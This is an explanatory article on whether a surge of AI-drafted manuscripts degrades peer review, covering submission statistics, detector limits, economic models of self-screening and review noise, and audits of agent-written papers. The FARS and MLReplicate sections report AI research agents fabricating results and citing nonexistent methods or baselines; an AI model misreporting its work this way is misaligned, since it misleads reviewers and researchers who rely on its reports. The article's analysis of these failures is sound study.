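# Does a flood of AI-drafted papers lower the standard of scientific venues? What research on overloaded peer review predicts

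## How venues select papers, and what a lower standard would mean

Peer review is the practice of asking experts to judge a piece of research before a journal or conference publishes it. Scientists use the verdicts to decide what to read and build on, and universities and funding bodies use them to decide whom to hire and which projects to support. Reviewing takes experts' time, which is limited. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers have been able to produce fluent manuscripts with far less effort by using a language model (a program that generates text), and submissions have grown faster than the supply of people able to judge them. Many scientists fear that the extra papers will lower the standard of what gets published. Whether they will depends on how a venue (a journal or conference) selects papers and on which standard is meant.

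### From submission to verdict

When a biology journal receives a paper, an editor, often a working academic, reads the abstract, looks through the rest and may reject the paper without sending it to reviewers. Publishers call this desk rejection. If the editor thinks the paper has a chance, he or she invites experts on the subject until two to four agree to review it. Each reviewer reads the paper separately, writes a report on its errors, novelty and importance, and recommends acceptance, revision or rejection. The editor considers this advice and makes the decision. Most published papers go through at least one revision first, often with the same reviewers reading the new version.

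Peer review can be slow. Kochetkov, who studies research assessment, wrote in an August 2026 post on the publishing blog *The Scholarly Kitchen* that he had waited ten months for comments on one of his manuscripts. The editor-in-chief had managed to secure one review.

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their leading work at conferences, which review papers on a fixed schedule. Full papers for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) were due by January 28, and authors heard the result on April 30, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), which reports a randomized experiment on the conference's reviewing. The experiment covered 16,877 papers and included only those whose authors had agreed to the looser of two rules on reviewers' use of AI. Organizers of such conferences assign reviewers centrally, and an area chair, a senior researcher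 who oversees a batch of papers, reads the reviews and recommends a decision. There is also a desk check, which mostly catches broken rules, such as a paper that exceeds the page limit.

A journal with too many papers can make authors wait, but a conference that has promised decisions by April 30 has to find more reviewers or give each paper less attention. A venue's review load is the number of papers it sends to reviewers in a given period, and its reviewer capacity is the amount of competent reviewing time it can obtain. A venue is congested when submissions exceed its capacity, so that each paper gets less or worse attention.

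Reviewing capacity is hard to raise because, as Kochetkov points out, peer review runs almost entirely on volunteer academic labor. Academics review out of duty or curiosity, or because they want their own papers reviewed in turn, so a venue that needs 20% more reviews has to ask for 20% more unpaid work. The publisher Elsevier reports on its page *Advancing human progress together* that it had 4.2 million submissions in 2025, 37,000 editors and 1.9 million reviewers. That is more than 110 submissions a year for each editor. If every submission went to two reviewers, each reviewer would have to write more than four reviews a year for Elsevier alone. The actual number is lower because editors reject some submissions without sending them to reviewers.

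Authors seldom abandon a rejected paper. The biologists will probably send theirs to another journal, perhaps after a few changes, and review will start over there. Kochetkov says this happens because journals rarely share their reports with one another and authors often want a fresh start. A paper accepted by the third journal, with three reviewers at each, has used nine reviews.

### Four meanings of "standard"

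People who say that a venue's standard has dropped may mean that its accepted papers are worse on average, or that its choices are less accurate. Selection accuracy is the share of accepted papers that the venue would also have accepted if it had known every paper's quality exactly. Someone who has just had a paper rejected is more likely to mean that the outcome was luck, and that fresh reviewers would have decided differently. Readers outside the field mostly care how far they can trust a paper because a venue accepted it.

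These can diverge, as an invented example shows. A venue accepts four papers a year. Every paper has a true quality from 0 to 10, which nobody sees, and a reader can safely rely on any paper of quality 6 or more. In year 1 the venue receives ten papers, of quality 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3. In year 2 it receives twenty, two of the same quality for each paper from year 1. In year 3 it receives twenty papers with the same qualities as in year 2, but the reviewers now give a lot of weight to polish, meaning fluent writing and professional presentation, and one of the papers of quality 5 is beautifully written.

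| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the papers accepted | 9, 8, 7, 5 | 9, 8, 7, 7 | 9, 9, 8, 5 |
| Average quality | 7.25 | 7.75 | 7.75 |
| Selection accuracy | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Papers that fresh reviewers would accept again | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Papers a reader can rely on | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The venue gets worse at choosing from year 1 to year 2, when it misses half of the papers it should have accepted, which were both 9s and both 8s. Its accepted papers still improve, because there were more good ones to choose from. In year 3 the average quality of accepted papers stays the same and accuracy recovers. Fresh reviewers would agree on every paper, since the same prose would mislead them all, but one accepted paper in four is now unsafe to build on. High agreement between reviewers is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

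Reviewers' workload is separate from all four. Reviewers had twice as many papers to read in year 2 as in year 1, whatever happened to the accepted papers. The example's result also depends heavily on an unstated assumption that the ten extra papers were as good as the original ten. If they had all been of quality 4 or below, the best four would have stayed the same, and every additional mistake would have lowered the average.

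### What the submission counts show

Achim (2026) collects the main figures on submission growth in *The Verification Bottleneck*, an economic model of peer review for research that is easy to produce. Elsevier received 3.5 million submissions in 2024 and over 4.2 million in 2025, an increase of about a fifth. Springer Nature's submissions rose by more than 30%, to 3.1 million in 2025. Submissions to arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, rose 14.3%, from 248,823 to 284,486. The open-access publisher MDPI received over 669,000 submissions in 2025, up 12%, according to its annual report, *Scaling Open Access with Integrity* (2026).

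The rise continued into 2026. RELX, Elsevier's parent company, again reported growth of over 20% for the first half of the year in its *Half Year Results 2026* (2026). Kochetkov reports that journals using ScholarOne, a widely used submission system, received 33% more manuscripts in the first quarter than a year earlier. He also cites a study that associates language models with a 42% rise at the management journal *Organization Science*.

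These are counts of submissions, not of distinct papers. A manuscript that Elsevier rejects and Springer Nature then receives appears in both totals, so a rise in rejections at one publisher adds to submissions at others. Authors can also switch publishers. Erik Engstrom, RELX's chief executive, told analysts that concerns about research integrity may be leading authors to choose longer-established publishers. Authors normally post a preprint to arXiv only once, so arXiv's 14% is probably a better guide to the growth in new papers than the publishers' 20% or 30%, though only for the fields that use arXiv.

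Publication volume was growing long before ChatGPT. Over much of the twentieth century it grew by roughly 4–6% a year, according to an estimate that Achim cites. The number of research outputs indexed each year by Crossref, a registry of scholarly works, rose from 2.28 million in 2004 to 10.12 million in 2024, or nearly 8% a year, and ChatGPT existed for only the last two of those twenty years. Physics Today charts three decades of steady growth at arXiv. Publishers drove some of the growth. Kochetkov reports that over 70% of the yearly net growth in articles comes from a few big companies, and 27% from MDPI alone.

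Engstrom said Elsevier's submissions used to grow in the "high single digits", so a bit more than half of its recent growth needs a new explanation. Besides the rush to established names, he cited more researchers, more research money, and tools that make researchers more productive. He expects growth to settle in the low double digits.

In 2025 Elsevier published 795,000 articles, a little under a fifth of the number it received. In the first half of 2026 its submissions rose more than 20%, while its article count rose 7%. Engstrom presents this as growing selectivity. It may be, but a falling acceptance rate is poor evidence of a higher standard in any of the four senses. If most of the added papers are weak, a venue can reject far more papers without selecting any better than before.

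### Who wrote the text, and who did the research

"AI-written" covers very different uses of AI. At the light end, an author writes a paper and asks a language model to correct the grammar. In an AI-drafted paper, a language model wrote most of the text, whoever did the research. In an agent-written paper, an AI agent (a program that works through a long task by itself) also did the research, for instance by running the experiments. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) find the same range, from help with a literature search or a reply to reviewers up to systems that go from idea to finished manuscript. They caution that a demonstration of what such systems can do does not show how common they are.

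To estimate how much AI text is in circulation, researchers use detectors, which are statistical tests of wording. Pangram, which the ICML researchers ran on a subset of the reviews in their experiment, is a classifier, a program that has learned from examples of human and AI text and scores new text by which kind it resembles. For *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a simpler detector. They took abstracts from before 2023 as a sample of human writing, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and listed the word frequencies of each set. For any later abstract, they could then estimate what mixture of the two lists best accounts for its sentences. The AI share of that mixture, which they call α, ranges from 0 to 1, and the detector flags an abstract when α passes a chosen threshold, such as 0.1 or 0.5.

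Any detector misses some AI text and flags some human text. False flags can matter a lot even when they are rare. If 100 of 1,000 papers are AI-drafted, and a detector catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 900, it flags 108 papers. Eighteen of them, or one in six, are not AI-drafted. Error rates also depend on the detector, its threshold and the generation of models, so a rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to another. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that their detector uses only abstracts and almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit the model's output. When three French economists rebuilt it, it also wrongly flagged some abstracts from 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

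A detector examines only a paper's wording, so even a perfect one could not show who did the research. It would flag a paper by a chemist who spent two years at the bench and had a model write up the results, but not one that someone wrote without AI after having an agent run every experiment. The share of flagged papers therefore estimates how many were drafted with AI, not how many report research done by agents.

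### How many more papers AI adds

The most cited estimate of AI's effect on output comes from the same work by Kusumegi and colleagues. They analyzed about 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law), excluding the core AI fields because their own rapid growth would have distorted the result. They treated an author as having adopted a language model from the month the detector first flagged one of the author's abstracts, then compared the author's output before and after that month with that of similar authors it had not flagged. Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. Gains were larger for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions (up to 89.3% on bioRxiv) than for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries (23.7% to 46.2%). This fits the idea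 that the models save the most time for people writing in a second language.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), the economists who had rebuilt the detector, showed in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that the method of dating adoption produces such gains by itself. If a detector flags one paper in five at random, an author who posts one paper in a month has a 20% chance of a flag that month. With three papers the chance is 49%, since the probability of at least one flag among n papers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for each. So authors tend to be recorded as adopting AI in busy months. The month just before, which the study uses as its baseline, has no flag by definition, and months without flags tend to be quiet. If an author's monthly output follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, the baseline month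 averages only 1 − p of normal output, here 80%. Output then returns to normal, so the comparison shows a 25% gain for an author who changed nothing.

Renault and colleagues checked this in a simulation of 100,000 authors whose productivity never changed. When they dated adoption by an author's first flagged paper, a standard statistical test found a gain in 99.8% of cases. When they dated it at random, the test found one in 4.9%, about what chance allows. On the real arXiv data, their replication of the original analysis gave an average effect of 0.36 on a logarithmic scale, or about 43%. Flagging papers at random gave 0.30, and flagging any abstract that contained "data", "paper" or "find" gave 0.37, about the same as flagging signs of AI. The detector's false alarms from before ChatGPT gave 0.11. Renault and colleagues argue that this design cannot show an effect of language models on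 output, but they do not rule one out.

In August, the original team replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They accept that the artifact is real but argue that it explains only part of the gain. They point out that any flag tends to catch prolific authors, so the placebo groups contain many real adopters and would pick up a real effect too. They also compared their detector with a random flag set to fire exactly as often, and the detector's estimate was still higher, by 0.119 at the looser threshold and 0.183 at the stricter one (about 13% and 20%).

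The designs that avoid the faulty baseline are more informative. One compared the output of authors flagged in 2023 between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024. Output rose by 17.3% or 25.1%, depending on the threshold, and the same comparison on pre-ChatGPT data showed no effect. This design has no control group, so any general rise in output over those two years counts as an effect of AI. Another design has a control group and gives an increase of about 7%. That group includes authors who adopted AI later, which should lower the estimate.

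The remaining association is positive, but the published 36% to 60% should not be used as the amount that AI adds per adopter. A range of 7% to 25% is more defensible for the period, though even that may not measure what AI causes. A researcher with many unpublished results has good reason to start using a language model, and would have posted more papers anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues say they make no causal claim. All of these data also stop in June 2024, so they describe models that helped with prose, not the current agents that can also do the experiments.

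## Why authors hold papers back, and what happens when submitting becomes cheap

Authors screen their own papers when they decide where to submit them. A biologist with a modest result seldom tries the most selective journal in her field, because she expects to lose several months and some effort to a rejection. This self-screening saves reviewers time. It also gives the journal information without any extra work, since authors know things about their research that reviewers cannot see on the page.

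If submitting takes little effort, authors have less reason to hold papers back. How much a venue's quality then suffers depends on how much authors' self-screening was contributing to it. Bergstrom and Gross (2026) model this in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*. They adapted their model from one in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*, by the economists Adda and Ottaviani. That model was built mainly for research grants, where applicants face much the same choice.

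### The model

In the model, each author in a research community has one manuscript. An elite journal has room for a fixed share k of the manuscripts, and a second journal publishes the rest. Each manuscript has a true quality θ, which nobody observes and which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The author has a private impression X, equal to θ plus a random error with standard deviation σX. If the author submits, the reviewers produce a score Y, equal to θ plus an error of their own with standard deviation σY. The model uses σY to measure review noise.

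Submitting costs the author c, and publication in the elite journal brings a reward v. Only the ratio matters. If the reward is worth five times the cost, an author breaks even at a one-in-five chance of acceptance. Two conditions then determine the outcome:

- The least hopeful author who still submits has an acceptance chance of exactly c/v. In symbols, Pr(Y ≥ y\* | X = x\*) = c/v, where x\* is that author's private impression and y\* is the score a paper needs.
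- Accepted papers exactly fill the journal's space, so Pr(X ≥ x\*, Y ≥ y\*) = k.

Adda and Ottaviani proved that only one pair of thresholds satisfies both conditions, and that the outcome is stable. If the journal set its bar too high, too few authors would submit to fill its pages, and if it set the bar too low, it would accept more papers than it could print.

If a journal has room for a fifth of all manuscripts (k = 0.2), authors and reviewers judge quality equally well (σX = σY = 1), and the reward for publication is five times the burden of submitting, a numerical solution to the two equations shows that 55% of authors submit. The least confident of them expects their paper to be slightly below average. The journal accepts 37% of submissions. Accepted papers have an average quality of 1.07, compared with 0 for a lottery among all manuscripts and 1.40 for selection with perfect knowledge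 of quality.

If c halves, v/c rises to 10 and authors submit whenever they see at least a 10% chance of acceptance. The share who submit rises to 74%, so the journal has 36% more papers to review. It has to raise its bar, and the chance of acceptance for a good paper, one standard deviation above average, drops from 52% to 45%. Average accepted quality falls only to 1.03.

| | Authors who submit | Submissions accepted | Average accepted quality | Selection accuracy |
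|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward five times the cost | 55% | 37% | 1.07 | 61% |
| Cost halved, reviews as good as before | 74% | 27% | 1.03 | 59% |
| Cost halved, reviews noisier under the extra load | 78% | 26% | 0.94 | 54% |
| Everyone submits, reviews as good as before | 100% | 20% | 0.99 | 57% |

The loss in the second row is small because the added papers come from authors who had the least hope of acceptance, and reviewers reject most of them. About one in eight accepted papers comes from this group. Even if submitting were free and everyone submitted, average quality would be 0.99. With errors of this size, self-screening adds only 0.08 to the average quality that reviewers could achieve alone. But reviewers would have nearly twice as many papers to read.

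### Why more submissions can also help

Easier submission can raise or lower the quality of accepted papers. *Will anyone review this paper?* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025), an earlier preprint of the same work, describes two extremes. If authors knew the quality of their papers perfectly, a journal would do best when only the top authors submitted. If reviewers were infallible, it would do best when every paper was submitted, because the reviewers could find the best ones. Real cases lie between these extremes, and the ideal number of submissions depends on whether authors or reviewers judge quality better.

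Suppose authors judge their own work poorly (σX = 2) and the reward is only twice the burden of submitting. Then 34% of authors submit, and the accepted papers average 0.90 in quality. If the burden falls until the reward is five times as large, 66% submit and the average rises to 1.00, because many good papers had been held back by authors who underrated them. Making submission easier lowers average quality only once the venue already receives most of the papers it would want to see.

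### The feedback loop

In the second row of the table, reviewers handle 36% more papers and judge each one as well as before. Bergstrom and Gross doubt that this can last. Editors invite their most accurate reviewers first. When the review load grows, they must either ask those reviewers to do more or invite less accurate ones, and reviews get noisier either way.

Noisier reviews then draw in more submissions, which is the central result of Adda and Ottaviani. Suppose reviews become noisier and the journal adjusts its bar so that the submitter with the lowest chance of acceptance still has a chance of exactly c/v. Scores now track quality less closely, so every other submitter has a lower chance than before, and the journal would accept too few papers to fill its pages. It has to make acceptance easier, which raises the lowest chance above c/v, and some authors who were staying out now find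 it worth submitting.

Adda and Ottaviani also used grant applications to test whether noisier evaluation attracts more applicants. Until 2014 the European Research Council divided its money among panels within each broad domain, such as the life sciences, in proportion to the applications they received. From 2015 it applied the same formula across all panels. Adda and Ottaviani used reviewers' grades from the Research Council of Norway to measure how noisy evaluation is in each field. After the reform, a field whose evaluation was one standard deviation noisier gained about 0.4 standard deviations in applications. This is decent evidence for the direction of the effect, but the size does not carry over to journals, because under the European rule a field with more applicants also got more money, while a journal's space stays the same.

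So more submissions make reviews noisier, and noisier reviews encourage more hopeful submissions. How far this goes depends on how fast reviews deteriorate, which Bergstrom and Gross leave as an assumption. In one simple version, a venue has a fixed number of reviewing hours and its error variance (σY squared) grows in proportion to the load, as it would if a doubled load forced the venue to go from two independent reviewers per paper to one. Halving the cost in the first row of the table then raises submissions from 55% to 74%. The extra load makes reviews noisier, which brings in another 3 percentage points, and submissions settle at about 78%. Every 100 additional submissions attract roughly 17 more, those attract about 3, and further increases are negligible.

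In this example the loop adds little to the review load but has a much larger effect on the average quality of accepted papers, which falls to 0.94. That is 0.13 below the starting point. Easier submission accounts for about 0.04 of the drop and noisier reviewing for the rest.

Submissions would keep growing through this loop if each extra one attracted at least one more. In the example, that would require review quality to fall five or six times as fast with load as it does under the fixed-hours assumption. This could happen over some range of loads if, for instance, many good reviewers quit. Even then, submissions in the single-journal model are limited because each author has only one manuscript to send. At worst, everyone submits and reviewers can barely tell good papers from weak ones. Editors can also interrupt the loop with desk rejection, while having several journals tends to strengthen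 it because rejected authors can try again elsewhere.

Submissions can stay high after the cause of a temporary surge disappears. The surge makes reviews noisier, so authors still see a better chance than usual of getting weak papers accepted, and submissions come down in steps. Bergstrom and Gross suggest this as one reason why reported changes in reviewers' behavior after the COVID-19 pandemic may have lasted, though they have not formally modeled the timing.

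### What AI changes that the model holds fixed

In the preprint, Bergstrom and Gross divide the submission cost, c, into the work of preparing a manuscript for the elite journal and the value an author loses by not publishing elsewhere right away. A language model reduces the work but doesn't directly shorten the wait. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026), an analysis of economics journals, likewise treats waiting time as part of what keeps submissions in line with capacity. If delay makes up half of c, an AI system that eliminated the preparation work would only double v/c, which is the case in the table. AI could have a bigger effect where preparation is a larger share of c, as in grant applications. In a survey that Adda and Ottaviani cite, astronomers and psychologists who applied for US federal grants spent an average of 116 hours on an application.

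The effort of doing the research and writing the paper is not part of c. Every author in the model starts with a finished manuscript and only decides where to send it. Yet the most obvious effect of AI is that authors finish more manuscripts. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) instead starts with an author who has a set of candidate papers and must choose among them.

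As in the example of the venue that accepts four papers a year, the effect of extra manuscripts depends on their quality, and the model can put numbers on it. The arithmetic is simplest if everyone submits, where the average accepted quality was 0.99. Double the number of manuscripts, keep the journal the same size, and there are several possibilities:

- If the new papers have the same spread of quality as the old ones and reviews stay as good, the average rises to 1.24, because the journal now takes the top tenth of the pool by review score.
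- If the new papers are on average one standard deviation worse, it falls to 0.96. If they are two standard deviations worse, it is 0.95. Very weak papers do little direct damage, because reviewers reject nearly all of them.
- If the doubled load also doubles the error variance of the reviews, papers with the old spread give an average of 1.01, about where things started, and papers one standard deviation worse give 0.71.

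The bad outcome therefore needs two things at once, weak additional papers and reviewers who cannot keep up.

The model also takes the quality of each manuscript as given, which Bergstrom and Gross call perhaps its most substantial simplification. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) lets authors divide their effort between substance (what the paper establishes) and polish. In their model, a journal encourages more substantive work than a platform that only runs automated checks if reviewers reward polish, relative to substance, by less than a certain threshold. That threshold falls when polish takes less effort, provided competition for research resources does not change. A review process that did no harm when good prose took effort can therefore start to pull authors away from substance, even if reviewers behave as before. Their model also lets flawed papers,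 and correct but unimportant ones, enter through separate low-effort routes. This is closer to what editors worry about than a pool of manuscripts whose quality never changes.

Finally, some venues have no fixed capacity. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has traditionally accepted 20–25% of its submissions, so its program grows as submissions do. Adda and Ottaviani also study this rule, which they call "grading on a curve", and find that it makes the number of applications more sensitive to noise. In the worked example, if the journal had kept its 37% acceptance rate when the submission cost halved, 92% of authors would have submitted. It would have published 34% of all manuscripts instead of 20%, with an average quality of 0.78. Most of that drop in quality comes from the venue getting bigger, because even a journal that judged quality perfectly would average only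 1.08 if it published 34% of manuscripts. Readers who complain that conference papers have become worse may be noticing a larger program more than careless selection.

Under the same rule, no one would apply if evaluation were perfect. Authors who knew they were outside the top 37% would not apply, which would shrink the pool and therefore the number of places. The weakest of those who remained would then know that they would fail, and this would repeat until no one was left. Adda and Ottaviani call this the paradox of relative evaluation. Peer review is far too noisy for it to be a practical concern, but it shows that a venue with a fixed acceptance rate needs some uncertainty about who will be accepted to have any applicants.

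### How well authors know their own papers

Self-screening can only help if authors have some idea of how good their papers are. Varying the error in their private impressions, with review noise held at 1, shows how much the benefit depends on this knowledge.

| Error in the author's impression (σX) | Authors who submit, before and after the cost halves | Average accepted quality, before and after |
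|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect knowledge) | 44% → 57% | 1.15 → 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 48% → 63% | 1.12 → 1.06 |
| 1 | 55% → 74% | 1.07 → 1.03 |
| 2 | 66% → 90% | 1.00 → 1.00 |

Venues whose authors know how good their own papers are have the most to lose when submitting becomes easier, although they still end up with the best papers. Where authors can't judge this well, holding papers back barely improved selection, so easier submission only adds work for reviewers.

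*How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who had submitted to NeurIPS in 2021. Shortly after the deadline, the survey asked them for the probability that each of their papers would be accepted, and told them that the recent acceptance rate was about 21%. The median answer was 70%, and more than 5% of the answers were 100%. The conference accepted 25.8% of papers. Forecasts of up to 35% were fairly accurate, but above that level they had no relation to the outcome, so a paper whose author gave it a 90% chance was no more likely to be accepted than one whose author gave it 40%.

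The survey received only about a quarter of the possible answers, and some authors may have exaggerated for fear that reviewers or co-authors would see what they wrote. Authors may also be better at spotting a hopeless paper than at ranking the ones they submit, but the survey could not detect this because it covered only submitted papers.

In the model, overconfidence has the same effect as a lower submission cost. An author who believes a paper's chance of acceptance is almost three times what it really is will submit as if the reward were almost three times as large, which is a bigger change than halving the cost in the worked example. Fewer than 15% of the NeurIPS authors' estimates were below 40%. This means few of them were knowingly taking a long shot, the behavior that drives the model. Most authors whose papers were rejected had expected acceptance, and they would probably have submitted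 even at a higher cost. If that is typical of large conferences, self-screening there was already weak before AI drafting, and the increase in manuscripts matters more than the lower cost of submitting each one.

Authors do somewhat better at comparing their own papers with each other. Rastogi and colleagues asked people with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of a pair and rejected the other, the author had ranked the rejected paper higher 34% of the time. Co-authors ranking the same two joint papers disagreed with each other 32% of the time.

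The second figure gives a rough value for σX. If co-authors' errors are independent, two of them will rank a random pair of papers differently with probability arccos(r)/π, where r = 1/(1 + σX²). A disagreement rate of 32% implies a σX of about 0.9, close to the 1 used in the worked example. The true value could be higher, since co-authors share some errors, and shared errors don't cause disagreement. It could be lower, since two papers by the same team are probably closer in quality than a random pair, and so harder to rank.

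Authors look like better judges of their own papers when the test is later citations. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) had 1,342 authors rank their own submissions to ICML 2023, a total of 2,592 papers, and then counted citations over 16 months. The papers that authors ranked first averaged 20 citations, twice the average for those they ranked last. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were ranked first by at least one author. Su and colleagues conclude that authors' rankings predicted citations better than reviewers' scores did.

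Their evidence for this is stronger for rejected papers than for accepted ones. Among rejected papers, an author's top choice averaged 12.4 citations and the bottom choice 6.4. Sorting the same papers by final review score produced almost no difference (10.0 against 9.2). Among accepted papers, the top and bottom choices averaged 27.4 and 13.8 by the author's ranking, and 25.6 and 17.6 by review score. One paper with 979 citations strongly affects that comparison, because its authors ranked it first while reviewers scored it below the authors' other submissions. If it counts once in each average that includes it, the two gaps are about the same size without it.

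Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. Authors may talk more about the papers they like best, which alone would bring in citations. Su and colleagues adjusted for self-citations and for how early a preprint appeared, but they could not adjust for authors' enthusiasm for particular papers.

The two surveys are consistent if authors know which of their own papers is best but not how it compares with everyone else's. That knowledge is enough for a cap on submissions per author, but the decision to submit in the model requires authors to know how their papers compare with others'.

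NeurIPS ran its survey before ChatGPT existed, and the ICML deadline came two months after ChatGPT's release, so neither survey can show what authors know about AI-drafted work. Authors who use a model only for the writing presumably know their results as well as ever, but those who leave the experiments to an agent may know no more than a reviewer. If AI halves the effort of submitting and also doubles the error in authors' impressions from 1 to 2, then 90% of authors submit instead of 55%. Reviewers have about 65% more papers to read, and average accepted quality falls from 1.07 to 1.00 even if the reviews don't get worse. AI could instead make authors' impressions more accurate, if they use it to get criticism before they submit and take that criticism seriously. If the error falls to 0.5 and submitting still takes half the effort, 63% of authors submit and average accepted quality is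 1.06, almost the same as the original 1.07.

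## How good AI-drafted papers are when experts assess them

The models so far represent a paper's quality with a single number, but a paper can be bad in two ways. It can be flawed or fabricated, so its claims are unreliable because the authors made a mistake or never did the work. It can also be sound but unimportant, with true claims that hardly anyone needs. AI could add many papers of either kind, and it could also add strong papers that are both correct and important.

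Bichler and Gopal treat flawed and unimportant papers separately because each kind calls for a different defense. An editor can catch invented results by asking for the data and code. Such checks don't catch a trivial paper whose authors really ran the experiments, so someone has to judge its importance.

### The same flood, three accepted lists

Suppose a journal has room for 200 papers and receives 900, of which 300 are strong, 400 are sound but unimportant and 200 are flawed. Reviewers recommend half of the strong papers, 10% of the unimportant ones and 5% of the flawed ones, which makes 200 recommendations. Then another 900 papers arrive, all from one of these three groups. Reviewers recommend papers from each group at the same rates as before, and the editor fills the 200 places at random from the papers they recommend.

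| Added papers | Strong papers accepted | Unimportant papers accepted | Flawed papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 40 | 10 |
| 900 flawed | 122 | 33 | 45 |
| 900 sound but unimportant | 103 | 90 | 7 |
| 900 strong | 185 | 12 | 3 |

Reviewers have twice as much to read in each of the last three rows, but the journal accepts a very different mix of papers in each. Flawed papers damage trust most, because more than a fifth of what the journal publishes is then wrong. Unimportant papers push out more good work than flawed ones do, because reviewers find them harder to reject. But they also make the journal slightly more reliable, reducing the number of wrong papers from 10 to 7, so only readers looking for interesting work, rather than results to build on, would notice a decline.

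Adding strong papers improves the list of accepted papers but makes it harder for authors to get in. Of the 1,200 strong papers now competing, 85% are rejected, compared with half of strong papers before.

The recommendation rates are invented, and the outcome is sensitive to them. If fluent prose raised a flawed paper's chance of a recommendation from 5% to 10%, the first flood would put 73 flawed papers on the list instead of 45. An editor who could rank the recommended papers instead of drawing lots would lose fewer strong ones.

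### 166 papers from one automated system

The largest direct assessment covers machine learning papers written by AI agents. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads the literature, proposes a hypothesis, plans and runs the experiments, and writes the paper without human intervention. The system was given nine starting topics and left to explore from there. The run began on February 12, 2026, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), which uses the same papers. In 417 hours, FARS produced 166 papers at about $1,120 each.

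The team kept everything, including failures and negative results, and chose 88 volunteer reviewers from 583 applicants, mostly PhD students. Of those 88, 55 delivered 282 usable reviews covering 140 papers. They used the scale of a leading machine-learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The scale runs from 0 to 10 in steps of two, and a 6 means the paper just deserves acceptance.

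The average rating was 3.17 and the median was 2. Reviewers gave a 6 in 17.7% of reviews and never went higher. Sixteen papers (11.4%) averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one review. The other two were among the 95 papers with two or three reviews. If reviewers had given their sixes at random, one or two of those 95 would have received a 6 from every reviewer. The scores are therefore weak evidence that FARS wrote any paper that a panel would agree to accept.

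The same papers might do worse at ICLR itself, because the reviewers were told not to penalize short papers and to treat a carefully disproved hypothesis as a real contribution. But the reviews may also have been stricter in other ways. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and they were given the code, logs and raw output and told to look for problems, which few conference reviewers do as thoroughly.

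Reviewers scored FARS's papers higher on presentation (an average of 2.46 on a scale from 1 to 4) than on soundness (2.15) or contribution (2.00). They often praised the motivation and the design of the experiments, but 93% of the reviews also criticized the experiments, most often for testing an idea on too few datasets or in too few settings. The overall rating correlated much more strongly with the contribution score (0.74) than with the presentation score (0.45). Good presentation doesn't seem to help a paper much, at least when reviewers have the code.

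The reviewers also recorded integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers (27.9%). Twenty-one reviews described fabricated results, and 22 described methods or baselines that did not exist. Of the reviews that gave a 0, 43.5% reported an integrity problem, compared with 2.0% of those that gave a 6. A reviewer who finds that the reported numbers appear nowhere in the logs will naturally give a low score, but ordinary reviewers, who have only the text, may well not.

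Applying this mix to the invented journal gives a rough idea of its effect. Assume that 28% of the 900 added papers are flawed, 2% are strong, and the rest are sound but unimportant, which is generous to the rest. The journal would then accept 112 strong papers instead of 150, 72 unimportant ones instead of 40, and 16 flawed ones instead of 10, so most of the harm would come from unimportant papers displacing strong ones.

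Human-written papers, the baseline for any comparison, also have problems. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which researchers requested the data and code behind 204 randomly chosen *Science* papers and could reproduce about 26% of them. It also cites a more recent test in which an AI agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published computational physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. These tests differ too much from the FARS audit to show whether humans or AI do better, but they make the audit's 28% problem rate, found by people who had the code, less shocking.

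### Handing agents a prize-winning idea

FARS chose its own topics, so its low contribution scores might reflect weak topics more than poor execution. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoided this problem by starting from eight papers that had won outstanding-paper awards at ICML 2025. It reduced each paper to its hypotheses, experimental design, metrics and main findings, and gave these to six automated research systems.

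Of 48 planned papers, three were never produced and eight were under three pages, too short for review. Three AI reviewers read the other 37 and accepted ten. Three human researchers then read each of those ten papers and mostly rated them between borderline reject and reject. In 59% of the individual human evaluations, the reader found fabricated or unsupported claims. The overall ratings of the AI and human reviewers correlated at only 0.29, though with ten papers the true correlation could easily be much higher or lower.

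CycleResearcher, one of the six systems, only writes text and runs no experiments, at a cost of about $0.46 a paper. Human readers reported made-up or unsupported claims in 33% of their evaluations of its papers, the lowest rate of any system, and two readers gave it borderline accepts. AI Researcher, which does run experiments and cost about $17.72 a paper, had one paper in the final ten, and all three readers found such claims in it. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that readers who judge mainly from the text may be catching careless writing about results more than missing research.

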